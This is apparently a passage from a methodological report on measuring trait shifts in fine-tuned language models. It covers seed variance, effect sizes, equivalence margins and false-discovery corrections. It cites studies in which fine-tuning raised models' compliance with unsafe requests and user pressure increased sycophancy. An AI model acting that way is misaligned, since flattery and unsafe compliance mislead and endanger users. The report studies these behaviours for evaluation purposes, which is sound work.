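| Logic score | 56.2 | 35.6 | 54.0 |
| Responses without the requested answer line | 10% | 41% | 3% |
| Greek share of the text in a typical reasoning trace | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The three models, trained with different random seeds, answered the same questions and always chose the most likely next word, so the differences in their scores came from training. The 7.7-point gap between the best and worst runs was larger than any effect of data or training recipe that the researchers had measured. They say this control invalidated five conclusions they had already written down. They also say it requires one additional training run, although their own results cover three seeds.

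The standard deviation of the three accuracies is 4.4 points. To compare two procedures with 90% power at the 0.05 threshold, a researcher needs roughly

runs per procedure = 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × 4.4 / Δ)²,

where Δ is the true difference in points. This gives about 11 runs per procedure for the largest effect they had hoped to interpret, 6.3 points, and about 40 for one of 3.2 points. They could afford neither. The estimates are themselves very uncertain, because three runs say little about a standard deviation. The 95% interval for it runs from 2.3 to 27.7 points, and putting those two values into the formula gives 3 runs or about 400 for the 6.3-point effect.

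One of their remaining conclusions is stronger than this allows. Under the heading "Data selection does nothing", they report an accuracy of 69.5 with carefully chosen training examples and 69.0 with randomly chosen ones, from one run each. If the standard deviation of 4.4 applies here too, the 95% interval for the difference extends about 12 points in either direction, so selection could help or hurt considerably without the experiment showing it. Their comparison of training with and without a second phase is much better supported. They found a difference of 6.9 points across 15 separately trained models, and randomly shuffling the models' labels produced a difference that large less than once in a thousand times.

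Some behaviour hardly varied between seeds. The models always reasoned in Greek, and the median length of their reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words, compared with about 1,010 words for the original model. That drop of more than 800 words is large enough that no further runs are needed to confirm it. However, the share of responses without the requested answer line ranged from 3% to 41%, which is an exception to Kirouane and Petrocheilos's conclusion that behavioural measures are more stable than accuracy. Researchers surveying many traits therefore have to check the stability of each one separately.

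Safety behaviour also varies between training runs. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small open models on two harmless instruction datasets. They trained each combination with five seeds, saved the model after each of five passes through the data, and counted how many of 440 unsafe requests each saved model fulfilled. In the most extreme case, a Llama model after four passes, the share fulfilled ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed.

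Training does not account for all of that gap, because the gap apparently comes from tests in which the models also sampled their responses at random. With 440 requests and a rate near 0.78, this sampling adds noise with a standard deviation of at most 2 percentage points, so five evaluations of an unchanged model would typically span up to 4.6 points. The gap is also the widest among 20 combinations of model, dataset and number of passes, so most groups of five runs agreed more closely.

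Fine-tuning made the models more harmful in every case, so the claim that it reduces safety has good support in these models. Temperature had a smaller and less certain effect. The Llama models were on average more harmful at a higher temperature, but the ranges for the two temperatures overlapped so much that a researcher with only one fine-tuned model could have concluded the opposite. Differences between runs may also partly explain why earlier single-run studies disagreed about whether additional passes through the data make a model more or less harmful.

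*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) is the study closest in form to a trait survey. It measured 32 cognitive biases, such as the tendency to choose a higher number after reading a high one, in two models, each fine-tuned with three random seeds. On average, bias scores varied slightly more between seeds than scores on a knowledge test did. Some biases were close to zero with one seed and much stronger with another, so a survey of a single run could have reported either result.

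Averaging scores over three seeds helped, and the means had correlations of 0.49 and 0.59 with the scores of the original developers' fine-tuned versions. Itzhak and colleagues call these correlations strong, but about two thirds or more of the variance remains unexplained. Some of it probably reflects differences in method, because they trained only a small set of added weights and cut one dataset from 15 million examples to 350,000. Despite the variation between seeds, models still grouped more closely by the pretrained model they came from than by the instruction data used to fine-tune them.

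### Behaviour that the training data leaves open

*Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) measures variation between runs less directly. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which a model reads documents, here about how it should behave. In the paper's invented shipping world, a model assigns crews to voyages and can either follow a charter of fair rules or pick the cheapest crew. Both policies gave the same answer in the fine-tuning examples. The researchers then tested which policy the model followed when the two conflicted.

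Each result is based on 3,000 decisions by one model, so the standard error for that model is around 1 percentage point. But most results come from a single training seed, so this error does not include variation between training runs. The control models, which were trained only on unrelated text during midtraining, give some idea of that variation. Controls built on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 followed the charter in 40%, 32%, 26% and 43% of decisions. They are not exact repeats, because they were trained on different amounts of unrelated text. But the share did not rise or fall steadily with the amount of text, and differences between runs are a plausible explanation for the spread.

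A modest effect looks weak against that spread. At one of the smaller amounts of midtraining, text about the charter raised the share from 32% to 46%, less than the gap between the highest and lowest controls. The paper's main effect is much larger than that gap. In the largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, replacing 2% of the ambiguous examples with ones that favoured the cheapest crew cut charter-following from 90% to 13%.

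When every fine-tuning example followed the charter even where a cheaper crew was available, all four Gemma controls followed it 96% or 97% of the time. This suggests that runs behave more similarly where the training data determines the behaviour, although scores near 100% have little room to vary. The Greek models fit the same pattern, since every training example showed them which language to reason in. If the pattern is general, differences between runs are a problem for trait surveys, which mostly look for side effects that the training data does not determine.

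In an appendix, Baines and colleagues also repeated the final fine-tuning stage several times from the same midtrained model. Such repeats can show how much the final stage varies, but not how the results would change if the midtraining had gone differently, because they all share one midtraining run. To make a claim about midtraining, a researcher has to repeat the midtraining, which takes far more compute.

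### Why one unusual run can move many traits

In the Greek experiment, the run with seed 43 did worse on accuracy, logic and giving the requested answer line, and these declines were probably related. The researchers scored that line first, so a model that stops writing it can lose marks in every subject, even where its reasoning is sound.

A small change in a general habit can have similar effects. In one of the Greek configurations, a new seed cut the share of true statements that the model recognised as true from 84.7% to 17.3%, as the model began answering "unknown" instead. Kirouane and Petrocheilos attribute this to a change in the model's default answer rather than a loss of logical ability. In a trait survey, a slightly greater tendency to hedge could raise a run's scores for caution and humility and lower its scores for confidence and persuasiveness.

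The couplings that Hahm and colleagues found could also cause several traits to vary together between runs. In one experiment, they added documents linking discouraging friendships with recommending whisky as a present for classmates. Fine-tuning a model only on the rubber-duck style then made it recommend whisky in 64% of responses, although no document had described that style and the whisky recommendation together. If a random difference between runs strengthens one trait, coupled traits may also become stronger, but Hahm and colleagues did not test this.

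Averaging over traits does not remove such an error. Suppose 40 of the 300 traits all reflect how friendly the model sounds. If each had its own independent run-to-run variation of 3 points, the average of the 40 would vary by only about 0.5 points between runs. If they all move together, the average varies by the full 3 points. A survey of one unusually friendly run could then report 40 shifts that appear to confirm one another but go back to a single accident. Retraining is the most direct way to expose this, because the 40 shifts would probably shrink or reverse together in the next run. (The same dependence between traits also complicates corrections for multiple tests.)

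### Retrained control runs

The check that needs the least extra training is to run the procedure once more with a new seed and survey both models. Any difference between them comes from chance in training or from the ordinary noise of prompts, responses and judges. With 100 prompts per trait, the ordinary noise alone would give the 300 differences a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. If τ is 3 for every trait, the standard deviation will be √(2.5² + 2 × 3²), or about 4.9, because each model adds its own run-to-run variation. The developer can therefore estimate a typical τ from the observed standard deviation. This estimate is less certain than 300 differences might suggest, since one unusual run can move many of them, and it doesn't show which traits vary most between runs.

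To estimate τ for a single trait, the developer needs more runs. Suppose five runs, surveyed on the same 100 prompts, shift flattery by 6, 2, 9, 4 and 4 points. The mean is 5 and the variance between the runs is 7. Response and judge noise accounts for σ²/n, or 4, of that variance. The remaining 3 is the estimate of τ², so τ is about 1.7 points. With this value, the formula gives a standard error of 1.9 points for the procedure's average effect. Even with five runs, the 95% interval for the standard deviation between runs is 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate.

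Repeating a training procedure shows whether a shift recurs, but finding which part of the procedure causes it requires a separate control with its own repeated runs. Fraser and colleagues tested whether the content of the training data made their models less safe or whether any fine-tuning would do so. They kept the questions from their datasets, had the Llama model write its own answers, and fine-tuned it on those answers with five seeds. These models were much less harmful than those trained on the original answers, so the content appears to matter more than the fine-tuning process itself.

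### What a single run can still support

Most studies use one run per condition because training is expensive. Baines and colleagues note that testing a model on many more cases is cheap compared with training it again, and they considered additional midtraining runs impractical. Spending on evaluation is reasonable when the question concerns one finished model. If a company finds a 10-point rise in flattery, with a standard error of 1 point, in a model it is about to release, it has a reason to act whether or not another run would have shown the same rise.

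A single run per condition can also support a claim about the procedure if the effect is far larger than any plausible difference between runs, like the fall from 90% to 13% in the shipping experiment. The evidence is stronger when the effect recurs in different models or with different training data, as in the six combinations that Hahm and colleagues tested, because each combination requires its own run. This repetition is better evidence that the effect is general than of its size in any one setting.

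One run can show that a procedure is able to produce a harmful trait, but not how often it does. Kirouane and Petrocheilos had one poor result in three runs and suggest that roughly one run in three produces the trait, but the 95% Wilson interval for that rate extends from 6% to 79%. Clean results are also hard to interpret. If one run in ten produced a harmful trait, a developer who trained and tested five models would have a 59% chance of missing it.

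## Effect sizes and the smallest shift that matters

More prompts and training runs make it clearer whether a trait has shifted. Researchers can't tell from a p-value whether the shift is large enough to matter, because even a trivial shift produces a tiny p-value in a big enough survey. They need to measure the size of the shift, known as the effect size, and decide how large it has to be before they act on it.

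### Five measures of one shift

In the running example, flattery rose from 31 to 37 points. The simplest effect size is the raw difference, 6 points. It is in the units of the judge's scale, so readers need to know roughly how responses 6 points apart differ.

Researchers can also count the responses that reach a cut-off, such as 70 points, and compare the two rates. If each model's scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 25, then 5.9% of the old model's responses reach 70 and 9.3% of the new model's do, a difference of 3.4 percentage points. (The normal curve fits only roughly here, since it would put about one in ten of the old model's scores below zero.)

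Cohen's d divides the raw difference by the standard deviation of the individual scores:

d = (37 − 31) / 25 = 0.24.

By a convention from the psychologist Jacob Cohen, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. Some researchers divide by the standard deviation of the paired differences instead, to get a measure called d_z. Lakens (2017) points out in *Equivalence Tests* that the two measures are equal when the paired scores have a correlation of 0.5, as they do in this example. With a correlation of 0.8, d_z would rise to 0.38, although the new model would flatter no more than before. Researchers therefore have to state which measure they use.

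Cohen's h compares two rates, p₁ and p₂:

h = 2 arcsin √p₂ − 2 arcsin √p₁.

For the rates of 5.9% and 9.3%, h is 0.13. The formula gives more weight to changes near 0% and 100%. Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, measured how often models judged hotel reviews to be genuine, with and without a user disputing their first answer. For OpenAI's o3, the rate rose from 50.5% to 61.5% under pressure, which gives an h of 0.22. For GPT-4.1 it rose from 92.5% to 96.5%. That is barely a third as many percentage points, but h is 0.18. (The paper's headline average, a rise of 12.8 points, doesn't match its own table, where the six models average 11.2.)

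AUC is the probability that a random response from the new model outscores a random response from the old one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means that neither model tends to score higher. Ruscio and Gera (2013) trace the idea to a 1992 paper by McGraw and Wong, who called it the common-language effect size. If both models' scores are normal with the same variance,

AUC = Φ(d / √2),

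where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. A d of 0.24 gives an AUC of 0.57. This measure ignores pairing. On the same prompt, the new model outscores the old one about 59% of the time.

*Transforming the Area under the Normal Curve (AUC) into Cohen's d* (Salgado, 2018) provides tables for the reverse conversion. An AUC of 0.59 corresponds to a d of about 0.32, and an AUC of 0.74 to about 0.91. These two AUCs are close to the lowest and the average among the differences that Pope and colleagues validated after one real intervention. This report's table shows what effects of these sizes would mean for a trait that, like flattery, starts with a mean of 31 and a standard deviation of 25.

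| Raw difference | Cohen's d | AUC | Share of responses at 70 or more (5.9% before) | Cohen's h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 0.24 | 0.57 | 9.3% | 0.13 |
| 8 points | 0.32 | 0.59 | 10.8% | 0.18 |
| 23 points | 0.91 | 0.74 | 25.8% | 0.57 |

### When standardised effects mislead

Cohen's d helps when studies use different scales. In a trait survey, the judge scores every trait from 0 to 100, so d is less useful, and dividing by the standard deviation can distort comparisons between traits. Suppose nearly every response scores close to 5 for sarcasm, with a standard deviation of 2 points. A rise of 1 point then gives a d of 0.5, twice the value for flattery. A developer who ranked the traits by d would look into sarcasm first, although probably no user would notice the change.

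*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports extreme values of d, above 30, for a comparison with three runs per condition. The runs differed only because of small random variation on the provider's servers, so the standard deviation in the denominator was tiny. The paper warns against reading the result as a conventional effect size.

Standardised means are also hard to interpret when most scores are identical. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) compared how older and newer versions of a judge model scored the same research proposals. The mean score from Mistral-Small 3.2 was 0.45 standard deviations more lenient than the mean from 3.1. But the newer version gave 93% of the proposals the same score, so the main problem was that it had almost stopped distinguishing between them. Zhang and Yang call the standardised mean "a fragile summary" of such scores. Surveys of rare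 traits produce similar data, because almost every response scores zero.

An important change in a rare trait can also have little effect on any of these measures. Suppose the share of responses that encourage a distressed user to self-harm rises from 0.1% to 0.5%. Then d is 0.07, h is 0.08 and AUC is 0.502, all well short of a small effect. In a million such conversations, however, the number of dangerous responses rises from 1,000 to 5,000. The ratio of the two rates is 5, which reveals the change, but it would also be 5 if the rate rose from one in a billion to five in a billion. It is best to report both rates for rare traits, although 100 prompts are far too few to estimate them.

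### Mean scores and cut-offs

The main measure in the evaluation software Bloom is the share of conversations that score at least 7 out of 10. Gupta and colleagues defend cut-offs by arguing that what matters is whether the judge is reliable at the extremes. When they sorted 40 transcripts into low, medium and high scores, their best judge agreed with human raters most consistently on the low and high ones. But the cut-off counts a conversation that scores 7 and excludes one that scores 6, even though both are close calls.

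A cut-off discards information. A response that moves from 6 to 7 counts as a full change, while one that moves from 7 to 10, or from 1 to 6, doesn't count at all. In the flattery example with 100 prompts, the 6-point difference in means is 2.4 standard errors from zero, but the 3.4-percentage-point difference in rates, with a standard error of about 3.3, is barely one. A developer who compared only the rates would need more than five times as many prompts to see the shift equally clearly.

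The size of the difference also depends on the cut-off. The same 6-point shift raises the share of responses above 50 by 7.8 percentage points, the share above 70 by 3.4 and the share above 90 by 0.8. A researcher who tries all three cut-offs and reports the most striking result has made three comparisons.

Cut-offs are useful when training changes a few responses drastically. Suppose every response used to score about 30 for flattery. After training, 4% of them score 90 and the rest score 27.5. The mean is still 30, but 4% of responses are now highly flattering, where none were before. Real scores can also split into high and low groups. Gupta and colleagues instructed one model to show a quirk they named contextual optimism. According to Bloom's automatic summary, 60% of its conversations scored between 1 and 3, and 24% between 7 and 9. The mean lies between these groups and describes few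 of the conversations.

The choice between the mean and the rate of serious cases depends on how the trait causes harm. Mild flattery in millions of conversations may be a problem even if no single response is outrageous, so the mean is a suitable measure. For threats against users, a developer cares about the rate of serious cases. The developer can report both measures without a further correction for multiple comparisons, as long as it decides before the survey which one will determine whether the trait has shifted.

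### Setting the smallest shift of interest

Statisticians call the smallest effect that would matter in practice the *smallest effect size of interest*. In a trait survey, it is a margin around zero, such as 5 points in either direction. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, advises researchers to choose and justify it on practical grounds before they see the data. *When are scientific findings deemed practically or theoretically relevant?* (2025) reviewed studies that tested against such a threshold and found that some psychologists had set it after collecting their data, while others left it unclear when they had set it. A developer who has already seen a shift of 6 points can count it as meaningful by choosing a margin of 5, or dismiss it by choosing 7.

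One way to set the margin is to ask people what they notice, an approach Lakens describes in the textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*. In a study by Lakens and Anvari, participants rated their mood twice on a scale from 1 to 5, several days apart, and then said whether it had changed. Those who said "a little" had moved by an average of 0.26 points for positive feelings and 0.28 for negative ones, which suggests a margin of about 0.3. For flattery, a developer could show people pairs of responses and find the gap in judge scores at which they start to call one response a little more flattering. If that gap is 5 points, it is a reasonable margin for a trait that shifts evenly across prompts, but too wide for one that changes only on certain prompts, because an average shift of 5 points could also come from a rise of 50 points on a tenth of the prompts.

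For a dangerous trait, it makes more sense to base the margin on the number of people affected. Suppose a model has a million conversations a day with distressed users, and the developer would delay a release to prevent 100 additional dangerous responses a day. The margin is then 0.01 percentage points, which is far too small for a survey of 300 traits to measure, so this trait needs its own evaluation. The developer can use a one-sided test because only an increase matters. Few users would mind if a model became slightly more formal, so a margin of 10 percentage points may be strict enough for formality.

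Published studies of language models usually justify their margins in other ways:

| Study | Margin | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) | 3 points out of 100 | About 0.2 standard deviations, and less than human raters typically disagree by |
| *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) | 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 | About half a rating category |
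| *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) | 5 percentage points | Small beside the gap of 30 to 48 points between two groups of models, so negligible when choosing a model |
| *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026) | 0.2 standard deviations | Convention, and because 0.1 would need impractically large samples |

The margin in *Response drift across frontier large language models* comes closest to reflecting a practical consequence, because it refers to a decision that someone has to make. Readers can at least check what half a rating category means against the scale. A margin of 0.2 standard deviations has neither advantage, and in a trait survey it would be 0.4 points for sarcasm and 5 points for flattery.

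Lakens suggests that researchers who have no practical or theoretical basis for a margin use the smallest effect that their study has enough data to test. With 100 prompts per trait, that would be about 7 points. This margin reflects what the survey can rule out, but a developer could widen it by collecting less data, and it takes no account of harm. In the later textbook chapter, he recommends raw units over standard deviations, partly because a margin in standard deviations depends on the observed spread of the scores, which is only an estimate.

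A margin in points also depends on the judge. When Zhang and Yang replaced Qwen 3.5 with Qwen 3.6 as the judge, the scores for the same proposals rose by 0.33 standard deviations. With a standard deviation of 25, that would be about 8 points, more than the flattery shift. A developer who has changed judges since scoring the old model has to score the old model's responses again with the new judge.

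### Testing whether a shift is small

A non-significant result doesn't show that a trait stayed the same, but researchers often read it that way. Lakens searched one psychology journal and found 108 articles containing the words "no effect". In almost all of them, the researchers had inferred that there was no effect from a non-significant test.

In an equivalence test, the developer needs evidence that a shift is smaller than the margin. The null hypothesis is that the shift is at least as large as the margin, and the usual version checks this with two one-sided tests. Suppose the measured shift in humour is 0.5 points, with a standard error of 2.5 and a margin of 5. The first null hypothesis is that the true shift is −5 or lower. The measured shift is (0.5 + 5) / 2.5, or 2.2 standard errors above −5, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.014. The second is that the true shift is +5 or higher.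 The measured shift is 1.8 standard errors below +5, which gives a p-value of 0.036. Both p-values are below 0.05, so the developer can conclude that humour shifted by less than 5 points in either direction.

Checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin gives the same answer as running the two tests. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each one-sided test allows a 5% error rate at its own end. Combined with the ordinary test against zero, this check leads to quite different conclusions for the four traits in the table, even though all were measured equally well, with 100 prompts and a standard error of 2.5.

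| Trait | Margin | Observed shift | p-value against zero | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | ±10 | 5.5 | 0.03 | 1.4 to 9.6 | Shifted, but by too little to matter |
| Risk-seeking | ±5 | 4.0 | 0.11 | −0.1 to 8.1 | Undecided, possibly a large shift |
| Humour | ±5 | 0.5 | 0.84 | −3.6 to 4.6 | Any shift is too small to matter |
| Flattery | ±5 | 6.0 | 0.016 | 1.9 to 10.1 | Shifted, but perhaps by too little to matter |

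A developer who compares the results with the margins would give formality no further attention and collect more data on risk-seeking. If the developer used only the p-values, they would report formality and drop risk-seeking.

More data can settle an undecided result even if the estimate doesn't change. In an example from Lakens's chapter, two groups' moods differ by 0.32 points on a rating scale, and the margin is 0.5. With 15 people in each group, the 90% interval runs from −0.99 to 0.35, so the result is undecided because the interval includes zero and extends below −0.5. With 200 people in each group and the same difference, the interval runs from −0.498 to −0.14, so the groups differ significantly but by less than the margin.

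Many traits in the running survey would stay undecided. With a margin of 5 points for every trait, a trait passes the equivalence test only if its observed shift is smaller than 0.9 points. A null trait has a 28% chance of passing, so the survey would show about 75 of the 270 null traits to be stable. It would wrongly flag about 14 as shifted and leave about 180 undecided. Giving a null trait an 80% chance of passing takes about 215 prompts.

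Showing that a shift exceeds the margin is harder than showing that it differs from zero. For flattery, the whole 95% interval would have to lie above 5 points, so the observed shift would have to be more than 9.9 points. Isager and Fitzgerald recommend three-sided testing, a single procedure that checks whether an effect lies below, within or above the margin. They report that it neither raises error rates nor reduces power compared with the two one-sided tests.

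These tests apply to the mean, which can stay stable when changes in opposite directions cancel out. When Zhang and Yang replaced Gemma 3 with Gemma 4 as the judge, average scores fell by only 0.11 standard deviations, with an interval that included zero. But Gemma 4 scored the weakest third of the proposals 0.80 standard deviations lower than Gemma 3 did, and the strongest third 0.43 higher. A developer can look for this in a trait survey by comparing groups of prompts, though this requires additional tests.

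### Whether the margin is arbitrary

A sceptic could object that the 5-point margin is arbitrary. With a margin of 4.5, the developer could no longer say that humour was stable. The choice of margin also mattered in a real study, *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026), which compared listeners' ratings of a small model and GPT-4o mini on a five-point scale. The 90% interval for the difference ran from 0.002 to 0.229, so the two models counted as equivalent under the study's margin of 0.25. With a margin of 0.2, the result would have been inconclusive.

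The objection is right that statistics cannot supply the margin. But testing against zero also sets a margin, of zero, which is hard to defend in a large survey. Lakens's chapter describes the "crud factor", the tendency of variables in large psychological datasets to be slightly related for uninteresting reasons. The same probably applies to fine-tuning, since it changes weights that a model uses for many behaviours.

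Suppose the 270 null traits did move a little, with true shifts that vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1 point. Practically none would reach 5 points. With 100 prompts per trait, the ordinary test would flag 7% of them. With 10,000 prompts it would flag 63%. With a million it would flag 96%, and the developer would have a list of nearly every trait in the survey.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, reports the tightest margin that its data support instead of choosing one, because with more than 11,000 paired trials even effects far too small to matter would have been significant. For the four traits in the table, this margin would be 10.1 points for flattery, 9.6 for formality, 8.1 for risk-seeking and 4.6 for humour. Readers can compare these numbers with whatever margin they think right. Zhang and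 Yang report similar bounds and caution that these only rule out larger effects. The bounds don't show that two conditions are equivalent, because nobody decided in advance what would count as small.

A developer still has to decide which traits to follow up, and a margin fixed in advance is better for this than one chosen after seeing the results. Publishing the intervals lets others check how much the conclusions depend on the margin. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* gives results for margins of 5 and 7 points alongside its main one of 3. The wider margins add little, because any comparison that passes at 3 must also pass at 5 and 7; a margin of 2 would have been a harder test.

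## False discoveries across hundreds of tests

Intervals and margins help a developer judge one trait at a time. A survey of 300 traits also produces a list of traits that tested as shifted, some of them by chance. If the fine-tuning changed none of the traits, each test at the 0.05 threshold would still have a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the survey would produce 15 false alarms on average. If the tests are independent, about 95% of such surveys would produce between 8 and 22 false alarms, and only about one in five million would produce none.

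In the running example, 30 traits have shifted and 270 are null. The null traits produce 270 × 0.05, or 13.5, false discoveries on average, while the number of true discoveries depends on power:

false share of the list ≈ 13.5 / (13.5 + 30 × power).

With 100 prompts per trait, power is 80% for a shift of 7 points and 20% for a shift of 2.8 points. At 80% power, the developer can expect to detect 24 of the 30 real shifts, and 36% of the traits with p-values below 0.05 are false discoveries. At 20% power, the developer can expect to detect only 6 real shifts, and 69% of those traits are false discoveries. Most traits below the threshold can therefore be false discoveries when training has only weak side effects.

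### The family-wise error rate and the false discovery rate

Let R be the number of traits that the survey reports as shifted, and V the number of null traits among them. The *family-wise error rate* is the probability of at least one false discovery in a family of tests, meaning the set of comparisons that a correction covers:

family-wise error rate = P(V ≥ 1).

Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed a more lenient measure. The *false discovery rate* (FDR) is the expected share of false discoveries among the reported traits:

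FDR = E[V / max(R, 1)].

Dividing by the larger of R and 1 makes the share zero when the survey reports no discoveries. Lehmann and Romano (2005), in *Generalizations of the Familywise Error Rate*, call the share in a single survey the false discovery proportion. A developer never observes this proportion, because V is unknown.

If a survey reports 20 traits and one of them is null, the false discovery proportion is 5%. Under the family-wise error rate, the survey counts as a failure whether one or ten of the reported traits are null. The false discovery rate (FDR) is never larger than the family-wise error rate, so a method that controls the family-wise error rate also controls the FDR. The two rates are equal when every trait in the survey is null, because every reported trait is then a false discovery.

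### Three corrections on one list of p-values

Suppose a developer surveys ten traits, again with a standard error of 2.5 points for each. Without a correction, six traits have p-values below 0.05. The table sorts the traits by p-value and gives the threshold that each of three methods applies at each rank.

| Rank | Trait | Shift | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
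| 1 | Warmth | 9.0 | 0.0003 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | Hedging | 7.0 | 0.0051 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | Flattery | 6.0 | 0.0164 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | Optimism | 5.9 | 0.0183 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | Formality | 5.5 | 0.0278 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 | Curiosity | 5.0 | 0.0455 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
| 7 | Risk-seeking | 4.0 | 0.11 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |
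| 8 | Bluntness | −2.5 | 0.32 | 0.005 | 0.0167 | 0.040 |
| 9 | Impatience | −1.5 | 0.55 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.045 |
| 10 | Humour | 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.005 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |

The Bonferroni correction divides the error rate that the developer will accept, α, by the number of tests, m. With α = 0.05 and ten tests, the threshold for each test is 0.005, and only warmth passes. Each null trait has a probability of at most α/m of passing. The probability that at least one of them passes can't exceed the sum of these probabilities, so it is at most α, whether or not the tests are independent.

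Holm's method, which Sture Holm published in 1979, works down the sorted list. It compares the smallest p-value with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), then α/(m − 2) and so on. It stops at the first p-value above its threshold and reports only the traits before that point. Here it reports warmth and hedging, then stops at flattery, whose p-value of 0.0164 is above the threshold of 0.0063.

Like Bonferroni, Holm's method keeps the family-wise error rate at α or below. Suppose m₀ of the m traits are null. When the method reaches the first null trait on the list, it has passed at most the m − m₀ shifted traits, so the threshold there is at most α/m₀. The probability that any of the m₀ null traits has a p-value that low is at most α. Holm's method also never reports fewer traits than Bonferroni.

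The Benjamini–Hochberg method controls the FDR at a chosen level q. It finds the largest rank i for which

p-value at rank i ≤ (i / m) × q,

then reports that trait and every trait above it on the list. With q = 0.05, the search starts from humour and works upwards until it reaches optimism, whose p-value of 0.0183 is below 0.020. The method therefore reports four traits. They include flattery, even though its p-value is above its own threshold of 0.015.

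These results apply only if the developer surveyed ten traits. If the developer surveyed 300 and picked the ten most interesting, the correction has to cover all 300. The Bonferroni threshold is then 0.00017, and even warmth fails it. Flattery would pass Benjamini–Hochberg only if at least 99 of the 300 traits passed.

Bonferroni is still useful for confidence intervals. If the developer gives each of the 300 traits an interval of 3.77 standard errors, or 9.4 points, to either side, all 300 intervals contain their true shifts in at least 95% of surveys. *Multiple Testing, Multiple Comparisons*, a 2024 set of notes, points out that for many independent tests, a correction that uses the exact probabilities is hardly more lenient than Bonferroni. For 300 tests, the exact threshold is 0.000171 instead of 0.000167, so Bonferroni is strict mainly because it is designed to avoid even one false discovery.

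Permutation tests, which compute a p-value by randomly reshuffling the data many times, may be unable to reach such small thresholds. The smallest p-value from n reshuffles is 1/(n + 1), as Chandrahas (2026) notes in *evalci*, a software library for comparing language models. With 5,000 reshuffles that is 0.0002, so no trait in a survey of 300 could pass the Bonferroni threshold, however large its shift.

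### Why the Benjamini–Hochberg method works

Suppose the developer reports every trait with a p-value of at most t. If all m traits were null, about mt of them would pass, so mt is a cautious estimate of the number of false discoveries. Dividing mt by R(t), the number of traits that passed, estimates the share of reported traits that are false discoveries. Benjamini and Hochberg show that their method picks the cut-off that gives the longest list while keeping this estimate at or below q.

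The table applies this to the running example, with a true shift of 7 points for each of the 30 shifted traits.

| Cut-off for the p-value | Smallest shift reported | True discoveries | False discoveries | False share | Estimate mt / R(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.9 points | 24 | 13.5 | 36% | 40% |
| 0.01 | 6.4 points | 17.7 | 2.7 | 13% | 15% |
| 0.002 | 7.7 points | 11.6 | 0.5 | 4.5% | 5% |
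| 0.00017 (Bonferroni) | 9.4 points | 5.0 | 0.05 | 0.9% | 1% |

With q = 0.05, the method typically sets a cut-off near 0.002 and finds about 12 of the 30 shifts, while Bonferroni finds 5. The method also produces about one false discovery every two surveys, compared with about one every 20 surveys for Bonferroni.

Benjamini and Hochberg proved that their method keeps the FDR at or below (m₀/m) × q, which is 4.5% here, if the tests of the null traits are independent. The proof allows any dependence among the shifted traits. Traits in a real survey are often correlated, and the guarantee holds for some kinds of correlation but not all. Pope and colleagues use this method at q = 0.05 across all the behavioural differences they test in one dataset.

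The proof also assumes that the p-values are correct, and errors in them can inflate the false positive rate by a larger factor at strict cut-offs. If a developer wrongly treats four responses to each prompt as independent, 17% of null traits pass the 0.05 threshold, a little over three times the intended rate. At a cut-off of 0.002, 3.2% pass, which is 16 times the intended rate and gives about nine false discoveries instead of about 0.5.

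### What a controlled false discovery rate does not promise

The FDR is an average over many imagined surveys. In the example with 7-point shifts, roughly 58% of surveys would contain no false discoveries, but about one in ten would contain two or more on a list of around a dozen traits. Storey (2002), in *A direct approach to false discovery rates*, says that treating the rate as a guaranteed upper bound on the error in a given analysis gives "a false sense of security".

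He also objects that the average includes surveys with no discoveries, whose false share counts as zero. This matters when power is low. If the 30 traits have shifted by only 2.8 points, the Benjamini–Hochberg method makes at least one discovery in about one survey in six. The FDR over all surveys is still 4.5%, but the average false share in those surveys is about 28%. A developer who finds two shifted traits in a low-power survey should trust them less than "5% FDR" suggests.

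The FDR also does not show which of the reported traits are false. *MultipleTesting.com*, which describes an online correction tool for biologists, explains that the FDR describes the whole list and cannot be used to assess a single finding. The *local* false discovery rate is better suited to assessing one trait, because it is the probability that a trait with a particular result is null. If true shifts are 7 points, up as often as down, a trait that just passes the cut-off at 7.7 points has a 14% chance of being null, and a trait with an observed shift of 10 points has about a 1% chance. To calculate these figures, a developer has to assume or estimate how large the real shifts are, which is hard to do well.

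Large, obvious shifts also make it easier for other traits to pass. *False discovery rate control with compound p-values* (2025) quotes a warning by Finner and Roters about "cheating with FDR". A researcher who wants to establish one doubtful effect can test it together with another that is certain to be significant. If the doubtful effect is false, it makes up only half of the reported effects, so the researcher can test it at the 10% level and still have an FDR of 5%.

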